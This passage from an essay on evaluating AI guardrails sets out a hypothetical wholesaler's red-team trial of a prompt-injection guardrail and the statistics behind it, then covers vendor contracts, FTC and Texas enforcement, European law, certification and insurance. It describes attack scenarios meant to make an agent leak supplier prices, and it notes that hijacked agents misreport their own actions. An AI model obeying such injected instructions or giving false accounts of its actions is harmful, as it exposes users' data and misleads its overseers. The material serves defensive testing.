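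The logs contain suppliers' prices, so the wholesaler either runs the guardrail on its own servers or replaces names and figures before sending anything to Larkfield. The replacements have to keep the original layout, since format alone can change the false positive rate. Because logs can also contain real attacks, two employees read every flagged response before counting it as a false alarm.

The wholesaler chooses the sensitivity level using a separate set of 200 tasks. If it used the same 500 tasks that produced the result, it would tend to pick a level that happened to suit those tasks.

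The wholesaler's security staff and a contractor write 240 attack scenarios. Larkfield sees 40 of them during setup. The other 200, all within the scope statement, are held out until Larkfield has finalized the version and settings. Each needs its own idea as well as its own wording, so that the scenarios count as roughly independent. The wholesaler also tries a few attacks in images to learn what its other controls must catch, but doesn't count those against Larkfield.

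The scenarios run on a copy of the agent with fictitious suppliers, fake money and a mail server that delivers nothing. For each one, staff record three things:

1. whether the guardrail flagged the attack
2. whether the agent completed the harm, such as sending the price list to an outsider
3. whether the agent finished its legitimate job

Testers check the mail server and order system to determine whether the agent caused harm, and never rely on the agent's own report. It may be unreliable because attackers can hijack an agent without the user noticing. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* found that this happened on every model in what was probably the competition that NIST described.

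Staff also run the 200 scenarios with the guardrail switched off so that Larkfield doesn't get credit for attacks the agent ignores by itself.

### How many scenarios are enough

The number of scenarios determines how precise the result can be. A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result. For an expected detection rate *p* and an interval of plus or minus *w*, the number of independent scenarios needed is about

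*n* = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *w*²

Larkfield claims 88%. To measure that to within 5 percentage points, the wholesaler needs 3.84 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 0.05², or about 162 scenarios. It uses 200 to be safe. Because *w* is squared, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many scenarios. This is how the interval narrows for a guardrail that catches 90% of the attacks in a test:

| Scenarios | 95% confidence interval |
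|---|---|
| 50 | 79–96% |
| 100 | 83–94% |
| 200 | 85–93% |
| 400 | 87–93% |
| 1,000 | 88–92% |

A small company can still learn something from testing 30 scenarios. If a guardrail caught 99% of such attacks, it would miss three or more of the 30 in only about one trial in 300, so three misses are strong evidence against the 99% claim. Confirming a modest claim takes far more testing than refuting an exaggerated one, so a vendor with a careful scope statement should help pay for the trial.

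### A fixed time for the attackers

The wholesaler also hires two testers for three days each. They have read the scope statement and can see the agent's replies, including whether a message was blocked. The wholesaler gives them ten goals, such as obtaining another supplier's prices, and records how many they reach and how long the first success takes.

Without a time limit, a failed attack could mean that the product was strong or that the testers stopped early. The limit also makes two products comparable, if the testers are equally skilled and the order of testing is fair. Testers get better at attacking an agent with practice, so the product they attack last is at a disadvantage. One tester should therefore start with Larkfield's product and the other with its rival's.

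### The pass rule

The wholesaler writes down its pass rule before the first run, because after a month of work, with a discount about to expire, people can find reasons to accept almost any result.

| Measure | Pass if | Larkfield's result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks blocked | At most 25 of 500 | 19 (3.8%) |
| Attacks flagged | Interval not entirely below 85% | 168 of 200 (84%; interval 78–88%) |
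| Scenarios ending in harm | At most 4 of 200 | 3 (1.5%), compared with 22 without the guardrail |
| Adaptive test | No harm in the first eight hours, and no payment to a stranger at any time | First leak after five hours; no payment |

The trial doesn't contradict Larkfield's 88%, which lies within the interval. Even without the guardrail, the agent resisted 178 of the 200 attacks. The guardrail missed 32, and the agent carried out only three of those, or 1.5% of the 200. That 1.5% is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 4.3%.

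Larkfield fails the adaptive test. The wholesaler had decided in advance that if this happened, it would let the agent write only to known suppliers and give the testers another day. The payment rule held because the payment system enforces a list of approved suppliers, independently of Larkfield. If preventing the leak matters more than the convenience of writing to new suppliers, it is sensible to buy Larkfield and restrict the agent's mail. A buyer that couldn't impose that restriction should reject the product for this job.

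### After an update

When version 4.3 arrives, the wholesaler reruns the same 200 scenarios and compares each result with 4.2's. Suppose 4.3 misses ten attacks that 4.2 caught and catches two that 4.2 missed. If the update had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The wholesaler would do well to keep 4.2 until Larkfield explains the result. The wholesaler also reruns the harmless tasks, because an update that catches more attacks may also block more legitimate work.

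The old scenarios can show that a product has become worse, but they can't prove that it has improved, because Larkfield has already seen them. Each retest therefore also needs perhaps 50 new attacks.

Good release notes help customers decide when to retest. In its release of 26 August, Cloudflare said it had refined one rule's description and left "detection unchanged", and it marked another entry as a new detection. A customer can skip the retest for the description change but not for the new detection. In its release of 20 May, Cloudflare announced improvements to existing rules against "broad classes of web attacks" and recommended that customers keep watching their dashboards and adjust the rules' actions. The advice is sound, but customers couldn't tell from that wording which attacks to rerun.

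If a product changes every day, nobody can repeat the full trial each time. The wholesaler can run the old scenarios automatically every night, investigate any sudden drop in performance, and hire testers again every few months.

### Objections to publishing limits

Vendors object that attackers will read the scope statement too. An attacker who learns that a guardrail doesn't scan images will try an image, but a few attempts would have revealed the same gap. A customer who doesn't know about it may send scanned invoices through the agent for a year. Unfixed bypasses need more care. Larkfield tells customers that an unfixed bypass affects long documents and explains how to limit the risk, but it doesn't publish the method. It could also notify existing customers privately and wait a few weeks before adding the entry to the public version. A vendor can justify such a delay for the details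 of an open flaw, but not for a standing limit such as which languages the product supports.

The objection that candid vendors lose bids is harder to answer. They compete with claims like those in Indusface's sales page *AppTrana vs Cloudflare Enterprise*, which credits Indusface's own web firewall with a "zero false positive guarantee" and lists handling false positives as the customer's job with Cloudflare. Larkfield's 0.4% looks bad beside that guarantee. Indusface adds that it monitors false positives and resolves them "before impact", so the guarantee may cover its service rather than its detector's accuracy, but few buyers will work that out.

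A buyer can remove this disadvantage by sending every bidder the same form and treating a blank field as the worst plausible answer. A vendor that claims zero false alarms then has to state how many harmless inputs it tested. Even 3,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm would support only a claim that the false alarm rate is below about 0.1%. But a large vendor may not answer one small buyer, and until enough buyers ask, Larkfield will probably lose some sales by being candid.

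Only two people at the wholesaler need to use the scope statement. A security engineer has to read the page and turn it into a pass rule, and a buyer has to attach it to the order. Competitors and researchers will also read it to look for errors, which gives Larkfield a reason to be accurate. Some people object that nobody reads such documents, and that objection would be fair if the statement grew to 40 pages.

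The statement will also go out of date, for some products almost at once. *Cloudflare launches adaptive bot defence tool* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) describes a product that learns from live traffic and writes short-lived rules in real time, without scheduled releases, so there is no version for a vendor to enter in the form. A guardrail built this way would need a different entry, such as the lowest detection rate in weekly tests over the past three months, with the dates.

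An expiry date is enough for an ordinary product. Larkfield can mark its page as valid until 31 January 2027 or the next change to the detector, whichever comes first. "Version 4.2 caught 88% in October 2026" will still be true in 2028, and everyone will be able to see that it is old. A buyer can't tell whether "Stops 99% of prompt injections" is out of date, because it has no date. The contract determines whether Larkfield owes the wholesaler anything if the figures turn out to be wrong.

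## Contracts, advertising law and certification

If Larkfield's 88% figure is wrong, Larkfield may owe the wholesaler nothing. Its liability depends mostly on the contract, which the vendor usually drafts, and partly on advertising law.

### What a standard contract promises

Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) warrants that the company's cloud subscriptions will "perform materially to Published Specifications" for the whole term, and that its software will do so for three months. Published specifications are manuals, data sheets and similar documents that customers normally receive. An advertisement probably isn't one, so the advertised "99.07% vault" adds little or nothing to the warranty.

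The company also declines to warrant that its products "will protect against all possible threats whether known or unknown". No security vendor could honestly promise that, but customers can't learn from the disclaimer which threats get through.

If a subscription falls short of its specifications, Palo Alto Networks can correct it. If the company decides it can't, it refunds the prepaid fees for the part that failed. The customer has no other remedy under the warranty. For other claims, the company limits its total liability to $1 million or the price paid, whichever is greater, with exceptions such as fraud and gross negligence. It also excludes liability for indirect losses, including lost business, data and profits.

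The exclusion can matter more than the cap. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for a guardrail on these terms, and a hijacked agent leaks its price list, costing the company $400,000 in sales. The loss is well below $1 million, but the company would probably recover none of it because it is lost business. At best, the company would get back part of the $60,000 fee.

Other vendors set lower caps. ConductAtlas' *Cloudflare Terms of Use*, a third-party summary, puts the cap for Cloudflare's self-serve customers at the fees they paid in the previous 12 months. Companies that buy its AI detection fields are enterprise customers, so their cap would be in a separate contract, Cloudflare's *Enterprise Subscription Agreement* (2025).

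Lakera's website *Terms of Use*, as of May 2025, disclaimed any warranty that the site's information was accurate or current, and capped the company's liability at 1,000 Swiss francs a year. Those terms didn't govern Lakera Guard itself, but vendors advertise on their websites, so a buyer who relies on a number there should have it written into the contract.

### Bans on publishing test results

Palo Alto Networks forbids customers from disclosing or publishing "any benchmark, performance or comparison tests" of its products that they run or commission. The word "disclose" could cover a private email to another buyer. The company can advertise its good result from SecureIQLab, but a customer who gets a bad result in its own test may not share it.

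The $1 million cap doesn't apply to a customer who breaks this rule. The exclusion of indirect losses still applies, so the vendor might struggle to claim for lost sales. Even so, few companies would publish a test if their lawyers first had to work out what the vendor could claim.

Testing companies restrict their customers too. Mindgard's *Master Services Agreement* limits customers to internal use of their results and bars them from showing even a summary to a third party without consent, with exceptions such as disclosures required by law. A company that pays Mindgard to test its guardrail therefore can't freely warn other buyers of that guardrail. Some secrecy is reasonable, though, because a report may describe an unfixed flaw in the customer's own systems.

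Courts don't always enforce publication bans. In 2003, a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using a clause that forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without permission. The court objected to wording that could mislead customers about where the restriction came from, so the ruling didn't outlaw such bans in general.

These clauses make the lemons problem worse because they stop even willing customers from sharing their results. A buyer with any bargaining power should ask the vendor to delete the clause, or at least to allow publication after it has had time to fix any flaws.

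### Turning a scope statement into a warranty

A buyer can use the vendor's own warranty for this. If the product must perform according to its published specifications, the contract can name the scope statement as one of them. It should also state that the scope statement prevails over the general disclaimers, because otherwise an "as is" clause may cancel it. A clause for Larkfield could read:

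> Larkfield promises that its guardrail, set up as the attached scope statement requires, will perform as that statement describes until 31 January 2027. This promise also covers any update Larkfield installs. Either side may order a test by a tester both accept, using at least 200 new attacks within the scope statement. If the 95% interval for the detection rate lies entirely below 85%, the customer may cancel and recover all fees paid this year. Larkfield will tell the customer about any confirmed bypass within five working days. The customer may publish its test results after giving Larkfield 60 days to respond. This clause overrides any conflicting disclaimer elsewhere in the contract.

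A lawyer would need to adapt it, and would probably argue about who pays for the test.

The refund threshold has to be fair to both sides. In a test of 200 attacks, the refund is due if the guardrail catches 160 or fewer. A guardrail with a true detection rate of 88% would trigger the refund by chance in only about one test in a thousand, while one with a true rate of 75% would trigger it about 96% of the time. At a true rate of 80%, no refund would be due about half the time, so a buyer who cares about the difference between 80% and 88% needs a larger test.

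The refund depends on a test because a single incident proves very little. Larkfield promises a guardrail that misses 12% of attacks, so it hasn't broken that promise if an attacker gets through and steals the price list.

If a vendor promises that code in a sandbox can't open outgoing connections, a single connection breaks that promise, and logs from outside the sandbox can prove it. Buyers can therefore reasonably ask for compensation when a boundary like this fails, and for a refund when a detection rate turns out to be lower than promised. A vendor that refuses even the refund probably doubts the rate it claims.

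### Evidence before the claim

US advertising law covers claims that are not in the contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, and under its longstanding policy a company needs evidence for an objective claim before making it. Three of its cases concern products that, like guardrails, classify inputs as dangerous or harmless, or as genuine or fake.

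| Company and product | Claim | Problem alleged by the FTC | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, AI weapons scanners | Detects all weapons | Missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife | Court order, 5 December 2024 |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | A photo or video can't fool it | Too little evidence for the claim | Final FTC order, approved 5–0 |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98% accurate | About 53% on non-academic text | Final FTC order, 21 August 2025 |

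All three companies settled. Evolv and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. None of the products was a guardrail or an agent sandbox, so applying these cases to a claim like "blocks prompt injection" is an inference, though the resemblance is close.

The rule also covers advertising aimed at organizations. Evolv sold scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to an FTC notice in the Federal Register (2024), IntelliVision sold its software to manufacturers, large integrators and other large users, although some of it ended up in home security products.

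The Evolv case also shows the tradeoff between missed weapons and false alarms. Evolv had advertised that its scanners both detected weapons and ignored harmless items. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a student was stabbed with a knife that a scanner had missed. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, so the school couldn't get both advertised capabilities at the level it needed.

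The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave certain schools the right to cancel their contracts. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. The reason is probably that these schools had a chance to judge the product. A company that casually tests a guardrail for a month may weaken any later complaint without learning much.

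### Vague words and absolute words

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, supported the IntelliVision case in a statement published in the Federal Register. IntelliVision had also claimed "zero gender or racial bias". Ferguson accepted that people can define bias in several ways, but argued that the company hadn't chosen a definition and so needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation.

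That principle partly answers Herley's complaint that vague security claims are impossible to refute, because a vendor can't choose the most convenient meaning afterwards. On Ferguson's reasoning, a vendor that writes "blocks prompt injection" would need evidence that its product blocks all or nearly all injections, or would have to narrow the claim.

IntelliVision also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. Regulators often don't challenge such claims when nobody can measure them, but NIST tests and ranks facial recognition systems. Ferguson noted that IntelliVision's software wasn't among the top hundred. A guardrail vendor that calls its product "the most advanced" faces less risk because no accepted ranking exists. A good public laboratory test of guardrails could make such claims easier to challenge, both legally and commercially.

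### Workado's 98%

Workado's claim resembles the 98% in Check Point's press release, although Workado's product looks for AI-written text, not attacks. Workado said its detector worked on all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while customers submitted marketing copy. Detectors trained on chat prompts failed in a similar way when Liu gave them tool responses.

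Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the product "did no better than a coin toss" (quoted by the FTC). That may be unfair, because the FTC analysis describes the 53% as accuracy on AI-generated text, which would make it a detection rate. A detector that flagged 53% of AI text and only 1% of human text would be mediocre, but much better than a coin toss. Regulators, too, need to publish both the false positive and false negative rates.

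The FTC's *Decision and Order* sets a useful standard for evidence. Workado needs evidence that is sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness", both when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats it. A vendor under the same order could hardly keep repeating a score from June 2024 for a product that changes every day. Workado must also keep records of:

- the data it used for testing and where the data came from
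- the steps it took to avoid overlap between training and test data
- its reasons for thinking the test data suits the product's expected use
- test results and complaints that call a claim into question

An AI firewall vendor could use almost the same list. But Workado only has to show these records to the FTC on request, and doesn't have to show them to customers. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked for mandatory testing by outsiders, and the latter also wanted Workado to disclose its detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined, saying the order already gave enough protection.

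In May 2025 the FTC described a provision that would have required Workado to post a statement of the evidence for a claim within a day of making it. This would have given buyers something like a scope statement. The final order has no such provision, although its definitions still refer to one titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". The FTC said it had finalized the order without modifications, so the provision may have been removed during earlier negotiations and left in the May description by mistake.

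The standard of evidence is also unsettled. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the standards for AI performance claims to involve information about both testing and training. The Workado order refers to methods that experts generally accept as reliable. After the work of Nasr and colleagues, few experts would accept a fixed test as proof that a guardrail stops attackers who adapt, but many would accept it as evidence about known attacks.

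### What an FTC order costs

None of the three orders included a fine. The companies had to stop making unsupported claims, keep records and file reports, and Workado also had to email its subscribers about the settlement. Companies can be fined if they violate a final order, and in 2025 the FTC put the maximum at $53,088 per violation.

So a vendor has little to fear from the penalty for a first overclaim, even if the FTC pursues it. Vendor B in the earlier lemons example made $80,000 a year from each customer, more than the maximum penalty for one violation. A campaign can contain many violations, though, and bad publicity may cost more than a fine. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act because only the FTC can enforce it, and the FTC can't pursue every exaggerated product page.

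Politics could weaken enforcement further. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. On 22 December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant that people could use to write fake reviews.

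In the Rytr case, though, the FTC had objected to what users might do with the tool, not to performance claims, and it now considers that objection insufficient. In announcing the change, the FTC said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do. It had also finalized the Workado order under the same administration. In January 2026, the FTC's case pages for *Workado, LLC* and *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp* still showed final orders, with no sign that the agency had set them aside.

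### One error in 100,000

State officials can act too. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts and summarizes clinical notes. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same figure. A hallucination is a statement that an AI model makes up.

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) explains that the company's settlement with the state imposes duties through 2029. Pieces must clearly disclose its metrics and benchmarks and may not misrepresent how it measures them. It must also disclose harms and misuses that it knows about or reasonably could know about. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces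 denies wrongdoing, stands by its error rate and says the settlement wasn't financial.

By the rule of three, even a test that found no errors would need about 300,000 independent outputs to support an error rate below one in 100,000. Checking them at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Pieces may have had a quicker method, but a hospital would need to see it to judge the claim.

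The unit used to measure an error rate matters as much as the sample. If a rate of one error in 100,000 refers to sentences, and a typical note contains 50 sentences, then one note in 2,000 contains an error. Guardrail vendors can create the same confusion by counting false alarms per message rather than per task.

The duty to disclose knowable harms goes further than the FTC's orders and is the closest match to the "known bypasses" entry in a scope statement. It binds only Pieces, but Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) describes a newer Texas case against the health software company Epic Systems, which includes a deception claim based on how Epic dealt with hospitals. The word "consumers" does not appear in the petition. The article also says that even calling a technology "safe" in a blog post or interview could create liability in Texas. This warning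 is a lawyer's interpretation, and the petition gives only the state's side.

### European and British law

The EU's rule on advertising to businesses resembles the American one. Under its 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising, courts or authorities can require an advertiser to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or too weak. Member states decide who may bring a case.

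The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the product more than its advertising. Companies that sell software in the EU will have to design it securely, fix vulnerabilities and provide updates. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and meet most other duties from 11 December 2027. The Act covers a guardrail that customers install, but a pure cloud service can fall outside it. It may also do little about a classifier's ordinary misses, because letting an attack through isn't necessarily a vulnerability as the Act defines it.

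The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury to people and damage to their private property or data, so a wholesaler that loses its price list cannot claim under them.

Britain bans misleading advertising to businesses under regulations from 2008, but contract law may help a buyer more. In England, under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a buyer who signed because of a false statement can claim damages unless the vendor proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A vendor that never tested its claimed detection rate would struggle to prove this. Courts can also strike out unreasonable limits on liability in a vendor's standard terms. The buyer first has to show what the vendor said, so it helps to save dated copies of the sales page and ask important questions in writing.

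### What certificates cover

Vendors often answer questions about security with a certificate. For ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, an auditor checks whether a company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, reviews its AI systems and corrects problems. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls in areas such as security, availability and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months.

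Both certifications are worth having because a cloud guardrail receives a company's emails and contracts, and the buyer needs to know who at the vendor can read them. But an auditor can confirm that a vendor tests its guardrail every quarter and discusses the results, however bad they are. The certificate therefore shows that the vendor has a testing process, but not that the guardrail has a good detection rate.

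The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Lakera Guard* shows how easily readers can mistake a record of a vendor's security controls for evidence that its product works. The entry describes Lakera Guard as able to "detect and block threats such as prompt injections". The registry rests on a questionnaire in which vendors document their cloud security controls by answering yes, no or not applicable, and those answers can't confirm that description.

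AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer to providing real evidence because it combines a review of policies with technical tests of the agent, though a buyer would need to see the results and the details of the tests. A certificate for an agent doesn't apply to the guardrail inside it, because the model may be the main reason the agent passed.

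### Insurance and guarantees

An insurer that pays for losses has a good reason to find out which guardrails work, which is why the company behind AIUC-1 pairs its standard with insurance. But insurers still don't have enough data, and a policy may exclude losses caused by AI, so a buyer needs to read the exclusions before relying on it.

A vendor's overclaim can also put its customer's insurance at risk. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a policy because the customer had allegedly overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a login check that needs more than a password. A company takes a similar risk if it copies "blocks prompt injection" from a product page into an insurance application. It is safer for the company to state what it runs and what it measured, for example "We run a guardrail that caught 84% of attacks in our test."

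Vendors could also insure the result themselves. Akerlof mentions guarantees as a remedy for markets with lemons, and the earlier example shows why. Each customer there expects to lose $200,000 a year without a guardrail. Suppose both vendors promise to repay every loss that their product fails to prevent, and charge $170,000:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of supplying the guardrail | $110,000 | $20,000 |
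| Losses to repay | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Profit at a price of $170,000 | $20,000 | –$10,000 |

Only the vendor with the better product can afford the promise, so buyers can believe it without understanding the tests.

The financial promises described so far are weaker than this. Palo Alto Networks' refund depends on the published specifications, so it backs a detection rate only if those specifications include one. Vercel's million-dollar offer paid researchers who broke its sandbox, not customers who suffered losses. Indusface advertises a "guarantee" of zero false positives, but this entitles customers to money only if the contract specifies a payment.

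A full guarantee also has problems. A customer whose losses are covered may give its agent too many permissions, and the vendor and customer would argue over the value of a leaked price list. Many customers can also suffer losses at once. If one new bypass costs each of a vendor's 100 customers $200,000 in the same week, the vendor owes $20 million. A start-up may not have that much, and its insurer would face the same bill.
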